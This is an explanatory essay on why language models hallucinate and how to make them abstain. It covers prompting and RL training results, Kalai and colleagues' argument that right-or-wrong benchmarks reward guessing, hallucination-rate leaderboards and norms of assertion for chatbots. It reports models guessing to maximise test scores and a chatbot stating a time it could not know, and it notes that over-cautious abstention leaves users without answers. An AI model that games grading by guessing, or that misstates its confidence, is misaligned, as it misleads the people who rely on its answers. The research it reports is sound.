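| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule improved every model's score, but all ten still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Two faults contributed to the low scores. GPT-5 nano often answered when its stated confidence was far below the threshold. GPT-4.1 mini's larger fault was that its stated confidence was inaccurate. That confidence was usually only a few points below the threshold, so answering would have been a small mistake if the figure had been right.

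Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from some internal probability that fits its decisions better. But for these decisions to be sensible, that internal probability would have to be above 91% on questions the models mostly got wrong.

Zong and colleagues had more success with a prompt called I-CALM. It asks for a confidence and announces payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five principles, one of which is "Do not make assumptions without evidence." Because abstaining now earns something, answering pays only if c − (1 − c) > 0.4, which puts the threshold at 70%. After each abstention the researchers made the model guess, to find out whether the answer it had withheld was right. On PopQA, the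 set with many little-known subjects, the results were:

| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | answers 97%, 53% of them wrong | answers 29%, 22% wrong | answers 56%, 36% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | answers 99.9%, 44% wrong | answers 70%, 33% wrong | answers 71%, 32% wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | answers 96%, 68% wrong | answers 0.2%, 12% wrong | answers 45%, 52% wrong |

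With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong but only 19% of those it would have got right. A program that kept only the model's most confident answers did slightly better when it answered the same share of questions, with 32% wrong, but such a program did worse than I-CALM for the other two models. Each part of the prompt mattered for GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request to state its confidence, it answered only 25%.

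The model did not follow the arithmetic of the payoffs, however. Zong and colleagues changed one payoff at a time by a factor of 100, which moves the threshold drastically:

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | always abstain | 78% | 68% |

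Raising the penalty for an error a hundredfold had almost no effect. In the last row, a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 40, so abstaining is always the better choice, but GPT-5 mini still gave two thirds of the answers it knew. Announcing a reward for abstaining evidently makes the model more cautious, but a hospital could not use this kind of prompt to set a particular threshold for answering.

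### Training models to abstain

Developers can build the penalty into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to produce those that earn more reward. TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If training works perfectly, the model learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is then built into the model, so the model has only one position on the risk-coverage curve. A hospital that wanted a 90% threshold would need another model, trained with a penalty of 9. Researchers working on a related method, Reinforced Hesitation, trained a separate model for each penalty.

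Writing the required accuracy into the prompt would be more convenient. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, picked a target p at random for each training question, included it in the prompt, and set the penalty at p ÷ (1 − p), so that the threshold equalled the target. However, the trained model's behaviour did not vary with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a detail of the training algorithm.

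The algorithm collects several responses to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose four responses are wrong and four are abstentions, which earn 0. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer earns −1, which is 0.5 below the average. With a target of 90%, it earns −9, which is 4.5 below. The algorithm then divides these gaps by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The wrong answers end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1 whatever the target, so the model gets the same correction. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, and the model learns nothing from a group with only one kind.

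He and colleagues removed the division. This exposed the model to very large penalties at high targets, which can make training unstable, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards for those targets. The scaling doesn't change the threshold, because it multiplies every reward for a given target by the same positive number. They call the method RLEC. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, a model with four billion parameters abstained on about 49% of questions instead of about 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When forced to answer every question, the model was about as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way, so it had lost little knowledge by learning to abstain.

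An accuracy of 81% is short of a 90% target. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, missed its targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points when the researchers pooled the questions from all eight tests. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, it missed them by 37 points. It could answer only about 8% of those questions correctly, and its confidence evidently did not reflect this. The pooled figure would therefore mislead someone who mainly asked about obscure facts, just as the 95% accuracy of the system in the earlier example did.

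CalibraRL, a method by Zhang and colleagues, varies the reward for abstaining from question to question. During training, the model responds to each question several times. The method uses the number of right and wrong answers to estimate q, the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%, and sets the reward for abstaining at 0.5 × (2q − 1). If the responses include three answers and all are wrong, q is 0.94 and an abstention among the other responses earns 0.44. If all three are right, q is 0.06 and an abstention loses 0.44. The model thus learns to abstain on questions it tends to get wrong, without anyone labeling which questions those are.

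The benefit depends on what an error costs. Zhang and colleagues report results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and their figures imply the following for every 100 questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −102 |
| TruthRL | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 14 | −24 |
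| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 | 14 | −10 |

Compared with TruthRL, CalibraRL avoided about seven wrong answers and lost about seven right ones. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, these changes cancel out. With a penalty of 3, CalibraRL is clearly better, but a model that never answered would beat both. Learned abstention also carried over unevenly to other questions. A model trained on trivia gave more right answers than wrong ones on Natural Questions, but slightly more wrong than right on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents.

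### When the system does not know the stakes

All these methods need someone to choose a penalty or a target, and the right choice depends on the user. The question about fenfluramine might come in the same words from a student revising for an exam, who loses little from a wrong answer, or from a nurse about to give the drug. Some errors also do more harm than others, since 36 mg would be an overdose and 24 mg only slightly too little. Chow's 1957 paper allowed a separate weight for each type of error, but someone must choose those weights too.

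Abstaining isn't free either. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the rule in a form that includes a cost for rejecting. If abstaining costs d points, the threshold becomes

(L − d) ÷ (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a penalty of 1 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. For a doctor with the guideline on her desk, the penalty for abstaining, d, is close to zero. For the injured person whose deadline is near and who cannot afford a lawyer, d may be large, and a friend's fairly reliable answer may be much better than none. A system that assigns no penalty to abstaining will be too cautious with such people, who may then turn to a source less reliable than the answer it withheld.

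The user or the hospital could state the stakes in advance. A hospital might require 99% confidence for doses and accept 80% for questions about where to find a form. The experiments suggest that the hospital shouldn't rely on a prompt to enforce these cutoffs. Training with explicit targets works better, and so does a separate program that applies the cutoff, but both depend on confidence that is accurate for the hospital's own questions. Individual users would find it harder to state the stakes, because few people could say how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one, and a person who underestimates the danger of a drug would choose too low a penalty.

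The system could instead ask what the answer is for. This takes the user's time and is often unnecessary, because the system only needs to determine whether its confidence is above the threshold. If the penalty might plausibly be anything from 1 to 9, the threshold lies between 50% and 90%. Whatever the exact penalty, the system should then answer at 95% confidence and abstain at 30%, so asking is useful only when its confidence falls within that range. Asking for missing facts about the patient may help more, since they could raise the system's confidence.

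A third option is to give the answer with a qualification, such as "probably 26 mg, but I could not find the guideline". The user, who knows the stakes, can then apply her own threshold. The student may accept the figure, while the nurse may look it up. Neither an unqualified answer nor an abstention would suit both of them. This works only if the system's confidence is calibrated and tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

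## Why models guess, and how often

The ten models in Wang and colleagues' experiment kept answering questions they mostly got wrong, even when warned of heavy penalties. Kalai and colleagues explain such guessing in two stages. Pretraining leaves a model prone to errors even if all its training text was true. Later training then fails to remove the errors, because the tests developers compete on reward a guess over "I don't know". They posted this argument as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a version with an experiment in April 2026. They prove the claim about pretraining mathematically, but the claim about later training is an argument about incentives and needs other kinds of evidence.

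### From judging statements to producing them

The goal of pretraining is to match how often different statements occur in the kind of text the model learns from, including statements it has not seen. A program could avoid falsehoods by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting only true sentences from its training text, but it would not meet this goal. Kalai and colleagues show why a model that matches these frequencies well will usually make errors. Their proof compares producing statements with judging whether statements are valid.

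Divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and use them to make up a test. Half the test consists of valid statements, each appearing in proportion to its frequency in the training text. The other half consists of errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. The task is to mark each statement as valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We count a statement as marked valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of errors), and as marked invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

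error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The ratio in the middle is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks valid and the share of the training text those statements make up.

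The factor of two arises because errors make up half the test, with each error equally likely. If the model marks an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above 1 ÷ (number of errors). The test presents the same error with a probability of exactly half this threshold, so the model produces it more than twice as often as the test presents it.

The model can also mark valid statements as invalid. It gives each of these a probability of at most 1 ÷ (number of errors), so together they get very little. But if δ is small, the model gives everything below the cutoff about as much total probability as the training text does. In the training text, all of that probability belongs to valid statements. The rest of the model's probability below the cutoff therefore has to go to errors. Valid statements make up only half the test, so here too the error rate in writing is about twice the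 error rate on the test.

Suppose someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and the model always gives a date, spreading its probability evenly over all 365. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model marks every date as invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate on the test is 0.5. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. When the model writes a date, it is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

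The bound is of little use when δ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, much as it keeps a model's answers calibrated, because training tends to find the simple rescaling of probabilities that would remove the gap. A small δ is easier to achieve than an expected calibration error of zero, because δ is measured at only one cutoff. GPT-4 fits this argument, since it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

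The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of language and has a large δ. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. The assistants people use are trained further, which often makes them miscalibrated, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them.

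### Facts that appear only once

How many errors to expect depends on how many facts the model has no way of learning. Kalai and colleagues estimate this for facts that follow no pattern, using a method that Alan Turing devised. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species new to her list is about 20%, because species seen only once are a sign of how many remain unseen.

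Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday it gives only once. About 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will then be about people whose birthday the text never gives. A calibrated base model can only guess those dates, and almost all its guesses will be wrong, so its error rate on birthday questions should be at least about 20%. The once-mentioned birthdays matter only as an indication of how many are missing, and the model may have memorised every one of them.

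The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and the **singleton rate** is the share of them that answer a question the text answers only once. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on the amount of text. With a million examples it is almost 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of less than 8%. With a billion examples it is half a point, and the guarantee is about 19%.

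Kalai and colleagues also prove that the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such facts. A calibrated model can get near that rate by memorising every answer it has seen and spreading its guesses evenly over the possible answers to everything else.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The right answer to each question is random and tells the model nothing about the answers to other questions.
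- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training text contains no falsehoods.
- Users ask about different things in the same proportions as the training text does.

Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the training text contains falsehoods or offers several ways to state a fact. Dropping the first assumption, however, can reduce errors. If a woman's birthday is missing from the training text, a model can still infer it from her twin's. Many questions people ask assistants are more like this than like a stranger's birthday. For example, the maximum dose of a drug appears in guidelines, leaflets and reviews. The 20% figure is therefore an illustration of the theorem, not an estimate of how often chatbots hallucinate.

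The theorem matters for justification in the cases it covers, because a base model that states a birthday it never saw in training has no evidence for the date. Even the rare right answer is a lucky guess, like the "26 mg" from the assistant without a guideline.

### Errors with the evidence in plain view

Sometimes a model answers wrongly even though the question contains all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A model receives words as tokens, in this case perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

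A trigram model, an older kind of program that predicts each word from the two before it, has the same problem in a form simple enough to prove. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". The model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both cases, so it has to treat them alike and will be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. Training it on more text would not help, but a model that used earlier words as well would solve the problem.

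Training text can also contain errors, and a model may repeat a common misconception very consistently. Kalai and colleagues mention that later training reduces some of these errors. A model that repeats a misconception is reproducing its training text, not guessing in the sense used here, though few people would consider a popular myth a good enough basis for an answer.

### Why guessing survives later training

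Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The second model scores 64 points to the first model's 60, although it also gives 36 false answers. Adding a search tool does not change this, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

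Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests, including the science questions of GPQA, the programming tasks of SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a falsehood. Several of the tests use a language model as the grader, which may sometimes mark a wrong but convincing answer as right.

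Special tests for hallucination exist, but the researchers doubt that adding more would help much. If a model does slightly better on one such test and worse on nine famous benchmarks, most people will conclude that it has become worse.

The experiment in the *Nature* version measures this effect. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes that accompany its code, the researchers put all 4,326 of SimpleQA's short factual questions to four leading models under different instructions about abstaining. They also tried a consistency check, which withholds an answer when the model's attempts at the question disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores were:

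| Scoring | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Stated penalty of 1 for a wrong answer | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The same check made the model look worse by one measure and better by the other. If the stated penalty did not much change the model's own answers, the scores imply that the check withheld about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions. Losing some of those right answers may not matter much, because a right answer that changes when someone repeats the question was quite possibly a guess.

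This experiment shows that a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject a useful safeguard. It does not show that developers have done so, or that current models guess because of it. The training experiments described earlier do show that rewards can produce guessing. Llama 3 8B almost never abstained when Zhang and colleagues rewarded it only for right answers. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether the big companies' private training rewards resemble the scoring of public tests.

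### Open rubrics

An **open rubric** states the grading rules in the question. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a given threshold t, and stating the scoring: one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty for mistakes set so that answering raises the expected score only above t. (For a threshold of 75%, the preprint prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

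Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in research on hallucination, but most earlier tests didn't state them in the instructions. A model then has to guess how cautious to be, and the ranking depends on the penalty the testers chose. When the penalty is included in the question, one model can be the best at every confidence threshold, because it can answer more freely when errors lose few points and hold back when they lose many. Testers can check whether a model adjusts this way by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing the error rates. Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment **behavioral calibration**, and it doesn't require the model to state its confidence.

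They would also put the penalties into the well-known tests that developers already use. On SWE-bench, a model could then decline to submit a software patch that it expected to fail.

An open rubric does not by itself make a model follow it. GPT-5 mini's behaviour hardly changed when Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty a hundredfold. He and colleagues' training method brought a model close to its targets on average but left it far from them on obscure facts. So the proposal has to work indirectly, by giving developers a reason to train for the behaviour that the tests reward. But a company could do well on the revised tests and still ship a product that guesses, because many people would rather use a chatbot that always answers than one that often admits ignorance, at least until a false answer harms them.

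Another risk is that models learn to be careful only when a question includes a scoring rule. Users do not normally include one, and a model trained on questions with and without scoring rules might guess when there is none.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A penalty that reflected actual harm would differ for each question and user, so any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how bad an error is, and has no category for a reply that is true and useful but imprecise, such as "sometime in autumn" for Kalai's birthday. A single wrong date in a biography would make the whole text count as an error. The method also misses errors that depend on what the user meant, as when someone who wants to know about landlines asks about phones and gets a reply about mobile phones.

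### Reading a hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a prominent test, already subtracts points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed it to measure both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know the answer. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

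The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answered would get 0. When the test came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only two others scored above zero, and the rest would have done better by never answering. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44. This large improvement is consistent with the conclusion that the theorem sets no minimum error rate for models with further training.

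The site also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

This fraction excludes right answers, so a rate of 70% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 70% of the time. It doesn't mean that 70% of all its answers are false.

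Claude Fable 5.1, for example, got 68% of the questions right and had a score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Dividing 22 by the 32% of questions that it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. But of every 90 answers that were either right or wrong, 22 were wrong, which is 24%. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, from which we can work out its other figures:

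| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 58.6 |
| Wrong | 22 | 4.6 |
| Partly right or abstained | 10 | 36.8 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 24% | 7% |

The published scores are rounded, so these figures may be off by about a point. Fable 5.1 has the higher accuracy, but Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. A student who wants as many answers as possible, and can check them, might still prefer Fable 5.1.

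Comparisons between versions of a model can also mislead. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.1. This increase overstates any decline in honesty, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly, and there were fewer of those questions after accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, and the two models' main scores were level.

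MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September leaderboard, at 1%, but ranked far from the top for accuracy. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero.

Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy does not entirely solve the problem. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions replaces one abstention with a right answer, the gain in accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index. But the hallucination rate rises from 22 ÷ 32 to 22 ÷ 31, which subtracts 0.11. The index therefore falls slightly, even though the model gives no more wrong answers than before. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones, as the main score does,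 avoids this.

Whichever figure we use, the test grades answers against a key, so it measures the rows of the table in the hospital example, not the columns. Lucky guesses should be fairly rare among the right answers because the questions are open-ended. On a multiple-choice test with four options, by contrast, a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70% on average, and about a seventh of its right answers would be lucky guesses. The key may also contain mistakes, since a language model wrote the questions.

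Artificial Analysis does rule out one other explanation for high scores, that models memorised the public questions during training. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

The models also answer without tools, so their answers can come only from their weights. The test is therefore useful for finding out how a model behaves when it can't look anything up, but it is a poor guide to an assistant that can consult the current guideline. A hospital that applied the 24% figure to such an assistant would be using the wrong reference class.

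### Questions with no right answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so neither test shows whether a model recognises a question that has none. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 sets of questions to test this. Some questions are about things nobody knows, some leave out a necessary fact, and others rest on a false assumption. The 20 models they tested often answered anyway, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them 24% less likely, on average, to abstain when they should have, even in mathematics and science.

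This is compatible with OpenAI's account of the work by Kalai and colleagues, which reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. Reasoning helps a model reach an answer that exists, as it helped DeepSeek-R1 count the letters. But developers usually train models to reason by rewarding them for solving problems that have a solution, and training only on such problems does little to teach a model that some problems have none. If this is the cause, adding unsolvable problems to the training and rewarding the model for identifying them should help.

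Labelling a question "unanswerable" comes closer to judging justification than an answer key does, because the label means that no definite answer has a good enough basis. But it doesn't record why a model abstained. A model might decline to give the fenfluramine dose because the doctor had not mentioned the patient's other medicines, or because it declines most questions about drugs. Both replies would count as correct abstentions, but only the first would lead the assistant to ask about the other medicines and then give the right dose.

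## What an AI system commits to when it states an answer

Once the assistant knows what else the patient takes, it will probably state the dose flatly: "The maximum is 26 mg a day." A pharmacist who told the doctor the same thing would be making an **assertion**, which means stating something as a fact. People expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain her reasons, and take it back if it turns out to be unsupported. They also expect her to have been in a position to say it. Philosophers call a rule that specifies this position a **norm of assertion**, and they disagree about what the position is.

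### Four candidate norms

The main candidates are these:

- Assert something only if it is true. Matthew Weiner defended this rule in *Must We Know What We Say?* (2005).
- Assert something only if you know it. Timothy Williamson proposed this in *Knowing and Asserting* (1996), and it has become the dominant view.
- Assert something only if you justifiably believe it. Jonathan Kvanvig defends a version of this rule.
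- Assert something only if it is reasonable for you to believe it, and say it at least partly for that reason. Jennifer Lackey defended this rule in *Norms of Assertion* (2007).

Lackey's rule does not require the speaker to believe what she says. In one of her examples, a creationist teacher tells her class that humans evolved from an earlier species, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Lackey thinks the teacher speaks properly, although she neither believes the statement nor knows it.

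To compare the rules, suppose a pharmacist gives each of the four answers about fenfluramine and believes each one, even when she is guessing.

| Norm | (a) Guideline, "26 mg" | (b) Guess, "26 mg" | (c) Misprint, "36 mg" | (d) Guess, "36 mg" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | proper | proper | improper | improper |
| Knowledge | proper | improper | improper | improper |
| Justified belief | proper | improper | proper | improper |
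| Reasonable to believe | proper | improper | proper | improper |

An answer meets the truth norm exactly when it would count as correct in an accuracy score, and it meets either of the last two norms exactly when it is justified. The knowledge norm rules out both the lucky guess and the misprint.

Keith DeRose, who defends the knowledge norm, distinguishes between following a rule and acting reasonably in light of it. The pharmacist in (c) broke the rule, because the page she read carefully was misprinted and she did not know the dose. That verdict may seem harsh, but she had every reason to think she knew the dose, so her answer was reasonable. The lucky guesser had no such reason. A defender of the truth norm can draw the same distinction, and then the same speakers count as reasonable under all four norms. Lackey and Kvanvig reject the distinction. It may also make justification the standard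 for judging answers, when truth or knowledge was supposed to be the standard.

The norms in the last two rows give different results when a machine answers. If the assistant has no beliefs, it can't satisfy the justified-belief norm in any of the four cases, nor the knowledge norm if knowledge requires belief. Lackey's rule is easier to apply because we can ask whether the assistant's evidence would make it reasonable for someone to believe the dose, and whether the answer depended on that evidence. An assistant that had the guideline in its input but would have produced "26 mg" without it fails the second condition.

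### What people expect of a speaker

Which of these rules people follow is partly an empirical question. John Turri argues that knowledge is the norm of assertion. He starts from animal signals such as alarm calls, which other animals would ignore if too many were false. He thinks people keep assertion useful in a similar way, by criticising those who say what they don't know. In his earlier experiments, about three quarters of participants answered as if a person is right to make a statement only if it is true.

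In 2018 the philosopher Markus Kneer, in *The norm of assertion*, reported four experiments that gave evidence against the view that people should assert only what they know. In the first, 337 Americans read about June, who looks at a station clock that shows 5.30 when a friend asks her for the time. In one version the clock has stopped and the time is really 4.18. Hardly anyone thought it was really 5.30, yet 65% said that June should say it was, and 85% said that saying so was appropriate or permissible. In another version the stopped clock happens to be right. Of those who judged what June should say, 38% thought that she knew the time, but 95% thought she should say it was 5.30.

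The fourth experiment tested whether believing an answer is enough to justify giving it. In its scenario, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the Paris flight leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. When he had read this on the departures board, 93% of participants approved of his answer. When he had only a hunch, 16% did, although 85% accepted that he believed it.

Turri, in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, objected to the way Kneer had worded the possible answers. For knowledge, participants in one experiment chose between "really knows" and "merely believes". For assertion, they chose between "yes" and "no". Turri argues that people often answer a plain question from the character's point of view, whereas a contrasting pair makes them step outside it. He tested this with Kneer's story about Bob, who doesn't know that his friend Jill has replaced her American car with a German one.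 Among those who read that version, the results were:

| Possible answers | Bob should say her car is American | Bob knows it is |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("should" or "should not", "knows" or "doesn't know") | 93% | 60% |
| Contrasting ("actually should" or "only thinks he should", and similarly for knowing) | 22% | 2% |

The 60% figure supports Turri's objection. Bob can't know something false, so those participants were probably describing how things seemed to him. But the contrasting answers have a problem too, because some people may have chosen "only thinks he should" to show that Bob is mistaken about the car, without meaning that he would be wrong to speak. With either wording, more people thought Bob should say it than thought he knew it.

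*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) repeated two of the tests with 1,091 participants in three languages. In each country, between 75% and 83% said Bob should make the false statement. The questions were again plain, so Turri's objection still applies. It applies much less to the airport story, where approval in each country was at least 96% when Carlos had read the board and at most 12% when he had a hunch. Carlos believes his answer in both versions, so people who adopted his point of view would have approved of both.

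The firmest finding is therefore that most people consider guessing improper even when the speaker is sincere. A defender of the knowledge norm can accept this, since a hunch is not knowledge. The two researchers also agree that there may be more than one norm and that social rules have exceptions, but they still disagree about cases like the misprint.

All these speakers were human, and people may apply different standards to machines. Kneer now leads a project called Norms in Language-based Human-AI Interaction. HERA's *NIHAI*, the project's page at a European research funder, lists studies comparing the norms for chatbots with those for human speakers as still in preparation and gives no results. A finished study from the same project gives some reason for caution about assuming that the same standards apply. In difficult moral trade-offs, participants were more likely to prefer the fair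 option over the one with the greatest overall benefit when an AI system, rather than a person, was making the choice.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

A norm of assertion applies to the assistant only if the assistant makes assertions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) sets out a common argument that it doesn't. The argument is that sincere assertion requires a speaker who believes what she says and intends to communicate it, and chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions.

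In an influential reply, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller imagine an airport employee announcing over a loudspeaker that a flight leaves from gate 24, and a computer making the same announcement the next day. They ask why the second announcement isn't an assertion if the first was, since both have the same function and inform passengers for the same reasons. Someone who insists that assertion requires beliefs could call the computer's announcement a **quasi-assertion**, but the name would make no difference to passengers looking for their gate.

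In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models, unlike people, can't assert anything because they lack what he calls discursive respect. This is the disposition, normally present when one person tells another something, to take the listener's goal into account and try to get things right for her. He argues that respect within a shared activity has to be returned, because a person who benefits from it without returning it is taking advantage of the other. If a language model had discursive respect for us, we would owe it respect too, and he says we don't. He also argues that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, language models can't do it either, and if it doesn't, it differs from the way people pass on knowledge.

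The argument is weakest where it moves from what we owe a model to what the model can do. An assistant that asks about the patient's other medicines before giving a dose is in some sense responding to the doctor's goal, whether or not she owes it anything. Almotahari would answer that this falls short of respect, because real respect gives the one who has it a claim on others. He may be right, but then the dispute is mainly about moral standing. He suggests that models might be like reliable clocks, from which people learn things without being told them. If so, a doctor could still learn the correct dose from one.

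Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn have a different argument, which Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, examine in detail. Butlin and Viebahn think that only someone who is open to sanction can assert. This requires three things:

1. Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker responds to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

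People keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and training with human ratings arguably makes some chatbots responsive to these judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn doubt that anything can be bad for a chatbot, because that would probably require the chatbot to be conscious or care about something. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody would say the complaints had punished it.

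Williams and Bayne reply that assertion develops by degrees. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when someone asks what she did today may not grasp what an assertion requires, and losing credibility hardly harms her in the way it would harm an adult. But she is doing something close to asserting, which they call **proto-assertion**. They place chatbots in the same category because chatbots explain and defend their statements and seem to partly understand their words. The thermometer does none of this, although it meets the same two conditions for sanction. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything could be a speech act only in part.

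Proto-assertion seems a fair description of what chatbots do, but it doesn't determine which rules apply to them. Adults correct a toddler's statements to teach her to speak responsibly, and they don't rely on her for anything important while she learns, whereas a doctor relies on the assistant for doses from the first day.

Taking a statement back is also less of a commitment when the system loses nothing by doing so. *The Polite Liar* reproduces a 2024 exchange in which a chatbot gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the time, it apologised and agreed that it should not have given one. The correction was useful, but the system should have withheld the time. *Chatbot apologies* argues that even a chatbot capable of assertion might lack the agency and social standing to apologise. If an assistant also withdrew correct doses whenever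 a doctor questioned them, the doctor could not use its withdrawals to tell which doses were wrong.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that speakers who assert the first half present themselves as believing it, which the second half denies. If a chatbot has no beliefs, its statement "The maximum dose is 26 mg, but I don't believe it" would be true whenever the dose was right. A doctor would still find the statement bizarre, because she would take the first half as the chatbot vouching for the dose.

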